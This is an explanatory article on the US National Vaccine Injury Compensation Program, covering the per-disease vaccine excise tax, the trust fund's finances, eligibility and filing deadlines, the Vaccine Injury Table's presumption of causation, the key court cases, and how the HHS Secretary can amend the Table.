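# How the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Works: the Injury Table, the Vaccine Tax and the Trust Fund

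## Why the program was created and how a tax on vaccines pays for it

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) is a federal program that pays compensation for injuries and deaths linked to certain vaccines. It is a no-fault program, so claimants do not have to show that the vaccine's maker, or the doctor or nurse who gave the dose, did anything wrong. Congress created it in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, and it opened on October 1, 1988. The money comes from a tax on the vaccines. By August 1, 2026, people had filed more than 30,000 claims and the program had paid about $5.7 billion in awards and lawyers' fees, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that runs the program.

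### The bargain of 1986

Before the program opened, parents who blamed a vaccine for a child's injury had to sue for compensation. Many did in the late 1970s and early 1980s, especially over DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The health policy organization KFF, in *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), attributes the surge in lawsuits partly to sensationalized television programs about injured children. As legal costs rose, some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. Congress feared that the lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

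The 1986 Act protected vaccine manufacturers and the people who administer vaccines from most lawsuits. In exchange, it gave injured people a way to claim compensation without proving fault. Anyone seeking more than $1,000 from a manufacturer or administrator must generally go through the program first. After judgment, the claimant can either accept the judgment, with any money it awards, and lose the right to sue over the same injury, or reject it, forfeit the money and go to court. A claimant who has waited 240 days without a decision may also withdraw and sue. But the Act generally bars damages in these lawsuits for a vaccine's unavoidable side effects.

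HRSA's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) lists the program's aims as an accessible and efficient forum for the injured, an adequate supply of vaccines, and stable vaccine costs. The last two aims concern the vaccine market, and a program could meet them while serving claimants badly.

The law calls a claim a petition and the person who files it the petitioner. The petitioner files with the US Court of Federal Claims, and the respondent, or opposing party, is the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS). HRSA, which is part of HHS, reviews the medical records. Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary, and most petitioners hire their own lawyer. A special master, a court officer who works much as a judge does, decides the case. The court's judges appoint special masters for four-year terms, and the law allows no more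 than eight. If the petitioner wins, the Treasury pays the award from the Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund, which the vaccine tax funds. The manufacturer takes no part in the case and pays nothing toward the individual award, but it has already paid the tax on each dose it sold.

### Who owes the tax, and how much

Congress added the tax in a separate law in December 1987. Section 4131 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes the sale of a taxable vaccine by its manufacturer, producer or importer. That company owes the tax, not clinics, pharmacies or patients. Each dose is taxed only once, when the company sells it or uses it itself, and the amount is the same either way.

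Section 4132 of the *Internal Revenue Code* lists sixteen categories of taxable vaccine. They are vaccines against:

- diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis
- measles, mumps and rubella
- polio
- *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), a bacterium that can cause meningitis
- hepatitis A and hepatitis B
- chickenpox
- rotavirus
- pneumococcal disease, if the vaccine is of the "conjugate" type
- seasonal influenza
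- meningococcal disease
- human papillomavirus (HPV)

Each disease in that list is its own category. Vaccines not on the list are not taxed, and the program cannot pay for injuries from them. COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example.

The rate is 75 cents per dose, but a vaccine that falls into several categories owes the sum of the amounts for all of them. So the tax on a dose is:

**tax per dose = $0.75 × n**

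where *n* is the number of listed categories that describe the vaccine. A seasonal flu shot falls into one category and bears $0.75, however many strains of flu it protects against. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) falls into three and bears $2.25. An infant vaccine that combines diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis, polio, Hib and hepatitis B bears six times 75 cents, or $4.50. A fraction of a dose bears the same fraction of the tax.

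The tax is 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a dose of a combination vaccine is taxed at more than 75 cents. Descriptions of the program, including the Congressional Research Service's, often shorten this to "75 cents per dose," which is right only for single-disease vaccines. Rizek explains that "dose" here means each disease prevented. Applying the formula to HRSA's counts of doses distributed from 2006 through 2024, by type of vaccine, gives an average tax of about $1.10 per dose, even though flu shots, taxed at 75 cents each, make up nearly half of the doses.

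Vaccines expire, and buyers return many of them. The company that paid the tax can claim a refund, without interest, on doses that are destroyed or returned other than for resale, if it files within six months. It must also show that it has repaid the tax to the ultimate purchaser or agreed to do so, or that the purchaser has consented in writing to the refund. This condition only makes sense if the purchaser had already paid the tax as part of the price, so Congress evidently expected manufacturers to pass the tax on.

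### From four rates to one

The tax is now flat, but from 1988 until August 1997 the U.S. Code set four widely different rates. The table compares them with the current tax on the same vaccines. The last column uses HRSA data to show how many petitions for each vaccine ended in compensation between 1988 and August 2026.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose before August 6, 1997 | Tax per dose since | Petitions compensated |
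|---|---|---|---|
| DTP | $4.56 | $2.25 | 1,274 |
| MMR | $4.44 | $2.25 | 452 |
| Polio (oral and injected) | $0.29 | $0.75 | 169 |
| DT (diphtheria and tetanus only) | $0.06 | $1.50 | 26 |

Congress seems to have set the old rates according to the injuries each vaccine was expected to cause. DTP and DT differ only in the pertussis component, which accounted for $4.50 of the $4.56 tax on DTP. The ranking by tax also matches the ranking by compensated petitions, but this is only rough evidence, because the petition counts are not adjusted for the number of doses given and include petitions filed long after Congress set the rates.

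Even then, the tax was only loosely tied to risk. The $4.56 rate applied to any vaccine with a pertussis component, whether it contained whole bacteria or only selected parts of them. A manufacturer that developed a pertussis vaccine with milder side effects would have paid the same tax. Such a vaccine, DTaP, did come into general use, and HRSA has recorded 619 petitions over it, compared with 3,986 over DTP.

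The flat rate ended the link between a vaccine's tax and the harm it was expected to cause. Since August 6, 1997, the tax has depended only on how many listed categories the vaccine falls into. DTP's tax halved, while DT's rose to 25 times its previous level. The text of the 1997 amendment gives no reasons for the new rate, but a flat rate lets Congress tax a new vaccine without first estimating how much harm it will do. The amendment also expanded the list to ten categories by adding Hib, hepatitis B and chickenpox vaccines and by counting the components of DTP and MMR separately. Congress added rotavirus vaccines in 1998, pneumococcal conjugate vaccines in 1999, hepatitis A and influenza vaccines in 2004, and meningococcal and HPV vaccines in 2006. In 2013 it widened the influenza category, which had covered only three-strain vaccines, to all seasonal flu vaccines.

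A flat rate also means that the tax on some vaccines helps pay for injuries from others. Flu shots are the clearest case today. Based on HRSA's dose counts, they should have produced about a third of the tax revenue between 2006 and 2024, but flu was the first vaccine named in three-quarters of the compensated petitions from those years. The imbalance in dollars is probably smaller, because many recent awards are for shoulder injuries from the injection itself, which KFF notes bring comparatively low payments.

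### A lapse, and attempts to change the rate

The vaccine tax lapsed on January 1, 1993, and Congress did not revive it until the Revenue Reconciliation Act of August 10. To recover some of the lost revenue, the act put a one-time "floor stocks" tax on anyone then holding untaxed vaccine for sale or use. A clinic with untaxed doses in stock therefore owed tax that the manufacturer would normally have paid. Doses that clinics had bought and used during the gap were never taxed. The act also removed a provision that would have ended the tax if collections exceeded the fund's projected liabilities. Since then, the law has not automatically limited the fund's growth.

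In March 1999 a bipartisan group of 27 House members proposed cutting the vaccine tax from 75 cents to 25. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccinate America's Children Now Act* (1999), would have temporarily limited refunds to the new rate, as Congress had also done in 1997. Without that limit, a buyer could have returned stock taxed at the old rate, collected the larger refund and bought again at the lower rate. The cut never became law.

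The tax rate is the same as it was in 1997, and the law does not adjust it for inflation. On July 14, 2026, Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to overhaul the program (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation*, 2026). The bill would raise vaccine taxes to help pay for faster claims processing and other changes, according to a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

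### What the fund may pay for

Section 9510 of the U.S. Code's tax title allows the trust fund to spend money on two things, and only as appropriation acts provide. The first is compensation for injuries and deaths from vaccines given after September 30, 1988. The vaccine must be taxable "at the time compensation is paid." Read literally, this means that if Congress struck a vaccine from the tax list, the fund could no longer pay for injuries from it, including injuries that had already happened. (Claims over vaccines given before October 1988 have their own account, which general tax revenue finances and which takes no new claims.)

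The second permitted use is the cost of running the program, up to $9.5 million a year, but the government spends far more than that. In *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the White House asked for $50 million from the fund for administration: about $23 million for the Justice Department, $15 million for HRSA and $12 million for the court. It asked for another $277 million for compensation.

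Money the fund does not need immediately goes into special Treasury securities, which mirror the prices of ordinary government bonds but do not trade on any market. The U.S. Treasury's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), a financial statement for the year to September 30, 2024, shows that about a quarter of the money was in overnight securities and that nothing matured later than January 2026. Because these holdings are short-term, the fund's income responds quickly to interest rates. The interest comes from the Treasury's general fund, so taxpayers at large pay the return on a balance built up by the vaccine tax.

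### The fiscal 2025 account

KFF reports that the fund took in $363 million in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 1, 2024, to September 30, 2025. This consisted of $131 million in tax, $169 million in interest and $63 million in "refunds." Expenses came to $314 million, and the fund ended the year with $4.66 billion.

The "refunds" are money that government agencies returned to the fund after receiving it as advances, not tax returned to vaccine makers, as the word might suggest. The table below therefore subtracts them from expenses instead of counting them as income. The 2024 figures come from the U.S. Treasury statement.

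| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Excise tax | 242 | 131 |
| Interest | 155 | 169 |
| Paid out to agencies | 257 | 314 |
| Returned by agencies | 15 | 63 |
| Net cost of the program | 242 | 251 |
| Surplus | 154 | 49 |
| Balance at year end | 4,609 | 4,660 |

(Because of rounding, some columns do not add up exactly.)

In fiscal 2024, tax revenue almost exactly covered the program's net cost, so nearly all the interest was surplus. In fiscal 2025 the cost barely changed, but tax revenue fell by almost half and no longer covered even the awards and lawyers' fees, which HRSA puts at $206.6 million. Interest covered the shortfall, which was about $76 million before any administrative costs.

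One year is limited evidence, and the tax figure is imprecise. The Treasury credits the fund each month with an estimate of the tax, then corrects it up to two quarters later, once the Internal Revenue Service has certified the actual amount. Some of the fall could therefore be a correction for the previous year. However, the few figures available for fiscal 2026 suggest a similar pattern. The fund took in $18.3 million in tax and $30.5 million from investments in October and November 2025, according to Rizek's figures. Awards and fees came to $183.5 million in the ten months to August 1, 2026.

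HRSA's total of $206.6 million for awards and fees is well below the $314 million in expenses that KFF reports, but most of the difference can be explained. Agencies returned $63 million, which reduces the expenses to $251 million. This matches the net outlays of $251.2 million in the U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances* for 2025, which divides them into $211.8 million that went through HRSA and $39.4 million that did not. The $39.4 million presumably went to the Justice Department and the court, which together received $32 million in 2024. The $211.8 million exceeds the awards and fees by only about $5 million, which is less than HRSA's usual administrative budget, so the figures still don't match exactly. Differences in the timing of payments may explain the rest.

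### What happens if the money runs out

The White House expects the fund to keep growing and to hold $4.82 billion in securities by the end of fiscal 2027. That growth depends heavily on interest rates. On a balance of $4.66 billion, a fall of one percentage point in the average return would cost the fund about $47 million a year, nearly all of the 2025 surplus.

Even if the fund ran a deficit, it would be far from insolvent, because its balance could cover about eighteen years of costs at the 2025 level with no income. Only a much larger volume of awards could exhaust it soon, which is one reason talk of adding autism to the program's list of presumed injuries matters for the fund's finances.

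If the trust fund cannot pay every claim, it pays claims in full in the order in which they became final, and the remaining claimants wait for more tax and interest to come in. Under section 9510 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, claims against the trust fund "may be paid only out of such Trust Fund," and the 1986 Act authorizes no payment from any other source, including the government's general revenue.

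## Who can claim, and how the Injury Table replaces proof of causation

To receive compensation from the trust fund, a petitioner must meet the eligibility requirements and establish that the vaccine caused the injury. The Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation, lists injuries that the law presumes the vaccine caused if the first symptoms came soon enough after the dose. For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove causation.

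### Who can file

The eligibility rules are in section 300aa-11 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Petitions for compensation*. The injured person must have received a vaccine that the Table covers, except for people who caught polio from someone who had received the oral vaccine, which contains live virus. Adults can claim as well as children, and many have done so since the program began covering flu vaccines in 2005.

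The person must normally have received the dose in the United States. Doses abroad count for US citizens serving in the military or working for the federal government, and for their dependents. They also count for anyone who received a vaccine from a US-based manufacturer and returned to the United States within six months. A legal representative files for a child, a disabled person or someone who has died. Since 2016, the law has treated a vaccine given to a pregnant woman as a dose to her and to each child she was carrying, so each can have a separate petition.

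The injury must also have had effects lasting more than six months after the vaccination, led to both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death. Someone who was gravely ill for five months and then recovered fully without surgery does not qualify.

Congress has loosened this test since the 1986 Act, which originally required effects lasting more than a year and more than $1,000 in unreimbursed expenses. Congress added the surgery route in 2000, two years after it began taxing rotavirus vaccines. That route suits the one injury listed for those vaccines, intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. An operation can cure an infant of this well within six months.

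A person who has already collected an award or settlement from a lawsuit over the same injury cannot claim. Under section 300aa-16 of the U.S. Code, anyone else claiming for an injury must file within 36 months after the first symptom, or after the first sign that an existing condition had become significantly worse, even if the diagnosis came later.

A petition for a death must be filed within 24 months of the death and within 48 months of the first symptom. If symptoms began on June 1, 2023, and the person died on June 1, 2026, the 48-month limit gives the family until June 1, 2027, one year after the death. When a change to the Table makes a claim newly possible or much more likely to succeed, people have two years from the change to file, provided the injury or death happened no more than eight years before the change.

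### What "no-fault" leaves to prove

Because the program is no-fault, petitioners do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was negligent. For example, a petitioner whose nurse put the needle in the wrong place does not have to show that the nurse was careless.

Unless the Injury Table supplies the causal link, the petitioner must show that the vaccine caused the injury or significantly aggravated an existing condition. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of eligibility and compensation*, a special master cannot rule for petitioners on their word alone, so medical records or a medical opinion must support the claim.

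Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go instead to a separate federal program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). Moving them into the VICP would require both an act of Congress and a change in the regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service. By June 2026, the CICP had paid 60 of the 7,407 claims it had decided since the pandemic began, according to HRSA figures in National Daily's *U.S. pays four additional COVID-19 vaccine injury victims, thousands still denied*.

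### How a Table entry works

Each entry in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaccine injury table* pairs a type of vaccine with an injury and sets a time window for the first symptom. The injury definitions that follow are binding, so an injury that does not fit its definition is not a Table injury, whatever the patient's doctor called it. The table below gives some of the current entries.

| Injury | Vaccine | First symptom | Main points of the definition |
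|---|---|---|---|
| Vasovagal syncope (fainting) | Most injected vaccines | Within 1 hour | Loss of consciousness from a brief drop in blood flow to the brain |
| Anaphylaxis | Nine groups, including flu, MMR and hepatitis B vaccines | Within 4 hours | Sudden, severe reaction in two or more organ systems at once |
| Shoulder injury related to vaccine administration (SIRVA) | Most injected vaccines | Within 48 hours | Pain and reduced movement, only in the injected shoulder |
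| Encephalopathy (disturbed brain function) or encephalitis (brain inflammation) | Pertussis vaccines | Within 72 hours | Acute illness, then at least six months of altered mental or neurological state |
| Brachial neuritis | Tetanus vaccines | 2 to 28 days | Pain and weakness from damage to the network of nerves that serves the arm |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Seasonal flu vaccines | 3 to 42 days | Nerve disorder, usually with weakness on both sides, that reaches its worst within 28 days |

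Some windows do not open immediately after vaccination. Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins the day after a flu shot begins too soon to qualify, presumably because the immune reaction that causes it takes days to develop. A few entries have no window. If a laboratory finds the vaccine strain of the chickenpox virus in a patient with a widespread rash, it does not matter when the rash began.

The injury has to match the vaccine. Guillain-Barré syndrome is on the Table only for flu vaccines, so in *Winkler v. HHS* (Federal Circuit, 2023), a man who developed it after Tdap, a tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis booster, had to prove causation himself. A combination vaccine is listed with the injuries of every vaccine group it belongs to. DTaP is both a tetanus vaccine and a pertussis vaccine, so the Table covers it for both brachial neuritis and encephalopathy.

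Published counts of the Table differ because some count injuries and others count pairs of vaccine and injury. The Table lists 14 different injuries, if encephalopathy and encephalitis count as one, but 47 pairs, because the same injury can appear under many vaccines. SIRVA and fainting appear 13 times each and anaphylaxis nine times, which makes 35 of the 47 pairs. Two of the pairs, for SIRVA and fainting after any new vaccine that joins the program, do not yet apply to any vaccine.

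The Table also covers complications of the injuries it lists, including death. This matters most for fainting, which rarely causes lasting harm by itself. But a person who faints half an hour after a shot can fall and fracture their skull, and the effects can last well beyond six months.

### The presumption, and how HHS can rebut it

A petitioner who relies on the Table must prove that the injury meets the definition and began within the window, and must also pass the eligibility tests. The law then presumes that the vaccine caused the injury, so the petitioner does not need an expert to explain how. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shalala v. Whitecotton* (1995), Justice David Souter summarized the rule as "if the post hoc event happens fast, ergo propter hoc." He was reversing the warning in logic that one event can follow another without being caused by it.

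The burden then shifts to HHS, which can defeat the claim by proving, by the same "more likely than not" standard, that something unrelated to the vaccine caused the injury. An infection, toxin, physical trauma or metabolic disorder can qualify if the evidence shows that it was principally responsible in the particular case. An unknown or hypothetical cause does not qualify, so the petitioner wins if the evidence doesn't show what caused a Table injury.

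The definitions take back some of this advantage. To have SIRVA at all under the regulation, a petitioner must have:

- no earlier trouble in that shoulder that would explain the symptoms
- pain that began within 48 hours
- pain and reduced movement in that shoulder only
- no other condition that would explain the symptoms

The last item requires the petitioner to show that nothing else explains the injury. HHS may therefore never need to prove an alternative cause, because it can argue instead that the injury was not SIRVA.

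The definition of encephalopathy is strict in other ways. A child under 18 months must have had a significantly reduced level of consciousness for at least 24 hours. Fussiness, poor feeding and inconsolable crying are not enough on their own, and neither is a seizure. The original definition, which still appears in the U.S. Code's *Vaccine Injury Table*, covered any significant acquired impairment of brain function. The current one also excludes cases due to an underlying condition unrelated to the vaccine, such as a genetic disorder, even if the cause of that condition is unknown.

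Timing can be hard to prove when a patient waited weeks to see a doctor. The law lets a special master find that symptoms began within the window even if the medical records leave out the date or give the wrong one, but only if the evidence as a whole shows that this is more likely than not.

### The first symptom must come after the dose

The Supreme Court case concerned Margaret Whitecotton, who received a DTP vaccine in August 1975, when she was nearly four months old. She had seizures that evening and again the next morning, within the three days that the Table then allowed for encephalopathy. But the special master denied the claim. He found that her head had been abnormally small before the vaccination, and he took this as a sign that the encephalopathy had begun earlier.

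The Federal Circuit reversed him, holding that any symptom within the three days was enough, even if others had come before. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the 1986 Act refers to the "first symptom." The justices reasoned that an injury can begin only once, so a petitioner who relies on the Table must show that no sign of it appeared before the dose.

A child who was already ill can still use the Table by showing that the condition became significantly worse within the window. The Act defines this as a change that leaves the person with markedly greater disability, pain or illness and a substantial decline in health. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in a concurring opinion that the Federal Circuit's reading would have made this route pointless, because if any symptom within the window counted as a new injury, nobody would need to prove that an old one had worsened.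 She also stressed that the Court's decision was narrow. It had assumed that the special master was right about Margaret's earlier condition, and the family could still contest that and argue that the vaccine had made her worse.

### Proving causation without the Table

A claim is off-Table if the injury is not listed for that vaccine, or if it is listed but began outside the window. The petitioner then has to prove that the vaccine caused it. The Federal Circuit's *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005) set out what that takes:

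1. a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury
2. a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for this person's injury
3. a suitable interval between the vaccination and the injury

The first part is about whether the vaccine can cause such an injury, and the second is about whether it did in this case. Timing alone is not enough, and neither is ruling out other causes. The vaccine need not be the only cause, but it must be a substantial factor without which the injury would not have happened.

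Eighteen days after a tetanus shot, Margaret Althen, aged 49, sought treatment for a constant headache and blurred vision, and within days she lost the sight in her right eye. Doctors later found a disorder that strips the protective coating from nerves in the brain. A neurologist testified that the vaccine was responsible and that the timing fit. The special master still denied the claim because Althen had no peer-reviewed research linking tetanus vaccine to her illness.

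The Federal Circuit held that the special master could not insist on published studies, because the law lets petitioners rely on medical opinion. The judges acknowledged that medicine had not established a link between tetanus vaccine and injuries like the petitioner's. But they concluded that Congress wanted petitioners to win close cases, since direct proof of how a vaccine injured someone seldom exists.

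This makes the off-Table route easier than a scientific standard of proof would, and it means an award can rest on a connection that researchers have not confirmed. The route is still much harder than the Table, because the petitioner needs a persuasive expert and HHS can bring its own. The test has not changed since, and the Federal Circuit applied it again in *Townsend v. HHS* (2026), to a claim that a flu vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis.

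### An example: shoulder pain after a flu shot

Suppose a healthy woman gets a flu shot in her left arm at 9 a.m. on October 1, 2026. At 9 p.m. on October 2, 36 hours later, her left shoulder starts to hurt, and soon she cannot raise the arm fully. She has never had trouble with that shoulder, the pain does not spread, and her doctor finds no nerve damage or other explanation.

Her injury meets the definition of SIRVA, and it began within 48 hours. If the pain or stiffness lasts beyond April 1, 2027, she also meets the severity test, and she has until October 2, 2029, to file. She does not have to explain how the injection hurt her. HHS could still win by proving that something else, such as a fall, caused the injury.

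If her pain had instead begun on day five, she would have missed the window by about three days and lost the presumption. Her claim would be off-Table, and she would have to pass the *Althen* test. The theory may be easy to supply, since the regulation itself describes how a needle or vaccine that enters the tissue around the shoulder joint is thought to cause inflammation. She would also need evidence, such as scans and a doctor's opinion, that this happened to her. The timing would probably be hardest to establish, because her expert would have to explain why a needle injury took five days to hurt.

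She can still use the Table only if the pain really began on day two and her doctor wrote down the wrong date. In that case, she can try to prove the true date with other evidence.

### How petitions end

By August 1, 2026, special masters and judges had decided 26,670 petitions since the program opened. According to HRSA's *Data & Statistics*, 13,310 ended in compensation and 13,360 in dismissal. These totals are a poor guide to a petitioner's chances today, because 80% of the petitions decided in fiscal 2025 were compensated and almost a third of all dismissals came in fiscal 2011 and 2012.

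HRSA gives more detail for petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, of which 14,970 have been decided:

| Result | Petitions | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 4,010 | 27% | HHS agrees that the vaccine probably caused the injury, or that the injury meets the Table's criteria |
| Court decision | 534 | 4% | A special master or judge rules for the petitioner |
| Settlement | 6,506 | 43% | The two sides agree on a payment |
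| Dismissal | 3,920 | 26% | The petitioner receives no compensation |

Settlements make up 59% of the compensated petitions. In a settlement, HHS does not admit that the vaccine caused the injury, and the court does not rule on whether it did. Both sides may settle to avoid the cost and delay of a full case, or the risk of losing it. HHS may also settle because of earlier decisions in similar cases. The vaccine probably did cause the injury in some of these cases, but a settlement is not evidence either way.

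Even a concession or a court decision can rest on the Table's presumption rather than on a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. HRSA notes that conditions are on the Table for policy reasons as well as scientific ones. The 11,050 compensated petitions may therefore include injuries that were never proven to be caused by a vaccine, and they leave out injured people who never filed. HRSA puts the rate at about one compensated person per million doses distributed in the same years, but its own figures, 11,050 petitions and 5.65 billion doses, give about two.

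Results vary widely by vaccine. Of the decided petitions that named a flu vaccine first, 86% ended in compensation, compared with 25% for HPV vaccines. The Table probably explains part of this gap. For HPV vaccines, it lists only anaphylaxis, SIRVA and fainting, so a petitioner who blames an HPV vaccine for any other illness must prove causation. But HRSA does not break the results down by injury, so we cannot use its figures to confirm the Table's effect.

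HRSA's table of petitions since 1988 also appears to contain an error. It lists 5,448 petitions for chickenpox vaccine, only 12 of them compensated, but the table for 2006 to 2024 lists 64 compensated petitions for the same vaccine. Most of the 5,448 probably belong in the category for petitions that did not specify a vaccine. The table since 1988 lists only two petitions filed in that category, while the 2006 to 2024 table lists 605 decided.

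A decision usually takes two to three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains that Congress meant special masters to decide within 240 days of filing whether a petitioner is entitled to compensation. But there can be only eight special masters. They closed about 1,300 petitions in fiscal 2025, and more than 3,400 were still pending at the end of that year. At that rate, the backlog alone would take more than two and a half years to clear. Disputed off-Table claims can take far longer. Townsend filed his petition over multiple sclerosis in April 2014, and the Federal Circuit issued its opinion in March 2026.

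## How the health secretary can change the Table

The Secretary of HHS is the respondent in every petition and can also change the list of presumed injuries, which affects how hard many petitions are to win. Congress wrote the first Vaccine Injury Table into the 1986 Act but allowed the Secretary to amend it by regulation. Past secretaries have used this power to add and remove injuries. The current Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, has raised the possibility of using it for autism.

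### The steps the law requires

Under section 300aa-14 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary can issue a rule to add an injury to the Table, delete one or change the time window for the first symptom. He must first send a draft to the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines (ACCV) and allow it at least 90 days to respond. He must then give the public a chance for a hearing and at least 180 days to comment. An ordinary change therefore takes at least 270 days. If the commission received a draft on December 5, 2026, HHS could not issue the final rule before September 2027.

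The Secretary appoints the ACCV's nine voting members: three health professionals, three lawyers and three members of the public. At least two of the public members must be parents or other legal representatives of children injured by vaccines. The lawyers must include one who represents injured people and one who represents manufacturers. The commission only gives advice, so the Secretary can change the Table over its objections. But the 90-day wait does not apply to a regulation the commission recommends, so a commission that agrees with the Secretary could speed up a change.

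A new rule applies only to petitions filed after it takes effect. Deleting an injury from the Table does not affect people who have already filed, but someone who was injured before the deletion and has not yet filed loses the presumption.

Adding an injury to the Table can help people who were hurt years earlier, because section 300aa-16(b) gives them a special filing deadline. If an injury joins the Table on January 1, 2028, for example, someone who suffered it in February 2020 could file until January 1, 2030, long after the usual 36 months. They could do so even if they had already filed a petition over the same injury, as HHS explained in the Federal Register (2017).

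Anyone can ask the Secretary to change the Table. The law calls this request a petition, the same word it uses for a compensation claim. Unless the request is "clearly frivolous," the Secretary must refer it to the ACCV, though the law sets no deadline for doing so. Once the commission has replied, or after 180 days without a reply, the Secretary must either start a rulemaking or publish his reasons for refusing.

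In March 2019 HHS published its reasons for refusing to add conditions including autism, asthma and tics to the Table. It found that "current scientific evidence does not support a causal association" between vaccines and these conditions, according to a letter to Kennedy from public health and administrative law scholars (Barkoff, Goldman and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a new vaccine also needs a tax

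HHS cannot bring a new vaccine into the program by itself. The usual route has three steps:

1. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends the vaccine for routine use in children or pregnant women.
2. HHS adds it to the Table, within two years if the recommendation is for children.
3. Congress taxes it.

The last two steps can come in either order, but under a 1993 law the Table entry has no effect until the tax does.

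Flu vaccine went through all three steps quickly. By 2004 the CDC was recommending a yearly flu shot for children aged 6 to 23 months. Congress added flu vaccine to the list of taxed vaccines that October, and coverage began on July 1, 2005. The Table has a placeholder entry for newly recommended vaccines, so HHS only had to publish a notice of coverage and did not need to write a new rule first. The program covers a vaccine for everyone who receives it, so the recommendation for young children also led to coverage for the millions of adults who get flu shots. At first the Table listed no injuries for flu vaccine, so petitioners had to prove that the vaccine had caused their injuries.

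Since 2023, the CDC has recommended a vaccine for pregnant women that protects their newborns against RSV, a virus that can cause severe lung infections. RSV vaccines are still not among the sixteen taxable categories, so the program cannot pay for injuries from them. The law requires the Secretary to add vaccines for pregnant women to the Table, but sets no deadline.

COVID-19 vaccines are also untaxed, and people who say the vaccines injured them have sued to get them onto the Table. One suit accuses HHS of missing the two-year deadline (Bloomberg Law, *Biden Health Agency Sued Over Covid-19 Vaccine Injury Process*, 2025). Another followed in February 2026 (Mealey's, *Florida Woman Seeks To Compel HHS Secretary To Add COVID Vaccine*, 2026). The plaintiffs' law firm, mctlaw, points out in *Why is RFK Jr. Blocking Changes that Would Help People Injured* that HHS added hepatitis B, Hib and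 chickenpox vaccines to the Table before Congress taxed them, which is a good argument that HHS need not wait for Congress. But even if the plaintiffs won, the new entry would have no effect until Congress taxed the vaccines.

HHS has also planned a separate list of presumed COVID-19 vaccine injuries for the CICP, which now handles those claims. It scheduled the proposal for November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

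### How HHS narrowed the original Table

The 1986 Table was short but generous, especially for DTP. This is what has become of its main entries:

| Injury | Time window in 1986 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| Encephalopathy after a pertussis vaccine | 3 days | 72 hours, with a stricter definition |
| Encephalopathy after MMR | 15 days | 5 to 15 days, with a stricter definition |
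| Encephalopathy after a tetanus vaccine | 3 days | Removed |
| Shock-collapse (sudden limpness, pallor or unresponsiveness) after a pertussis vaccine | 3 days | Removed |
| Residual seizure disorder | 3 days, or 15 days after MMR | Removed |

A child could qualify for residual seizure disorder without any other sign of brain injury. The first seizure after the dose had to fall within the window, and the child had to have at least two seizures within a year of the dose without a fever of 102°F or more. A child who had a seizure without such a fever before the dose did not qualify. Epilepsy often begins in infancy, when children receive several vaccines, so some children would have met this test by coincidence.

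In 1995 HHS removed residual seizure disorder and shock-collapse from the entry for pertussis vaccines and tightened the definition of encephalopathy. HHS relied on a 1991 review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, which found too little evidence to say whether DTP caused lasting brain damage. The original definition of encephalopathy listed changes in consciousness lasting six hours among the common signs, whereas the current one requires them to last 24 hours in a child under 18 months.

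The federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld the 1995 rule in *O'Connell v. Shalala* (1996). In *Terran v. HHS* (1999), a petitioner challenging the same rule argued that the Constitution did not allow the Secretary to change a table that Congress had enacted. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument because the Act itself lets the Secretary revise the Table. The same reasoning would support the Secretary's power to expand the Table.

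### Shoulder injuries: added, removed and restored

The largest recent expansion began with another Institute of Medicine review, published in 2012. It covered 158 pairings of a vaccine with a possible injury, and for 135 of them the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. Nine HHS working groups then reviewed the conclusions and newer research. HHS proposed a rule in July 2015 and received only 14 written comments. It held a hearing in January 2016 and issued the final rule in January 2017.

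The 2017 rule added shoulder injury related to vaccine administration (SIRVA), which a misplaced injection can cause, to the Table. One commenter wanted the definition to include pain that spreads to the neck or upper back. HHS refused because shoulder problems with other causes are common, and a looser definition would have covered more of them.

The rule also added Guillain-Barré syndrome for seasonal flu vaccines, on less direct evidence. Studies had linked the syndrome to the swine flu vaccine of 1976 and the H1N1 vaccine of 2009, and seasonal vaccines had included an H1N1 component since 2010. The ACCV recommended the addition on policy as well as scientific grounds, following one of its guiding principles that when there is credible evidence both for and against a change, the change should favor petitioners whenever possible.

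In 2020 HHS proposed removing SIRVA and fainting from the Table. It argued that Congress meant the program to cover injuries from vaccines themselves, and that SIRVA results from poor injection technique. It also argued that people who give injections badly should face ordinary lawsuits, which would encourage them to take more care. SIRVA by then also accounted for a large share of new petitions. The ACCV opposed the removal, but HHS published the final rule on January 21, 2021, the day after President Biden took office.

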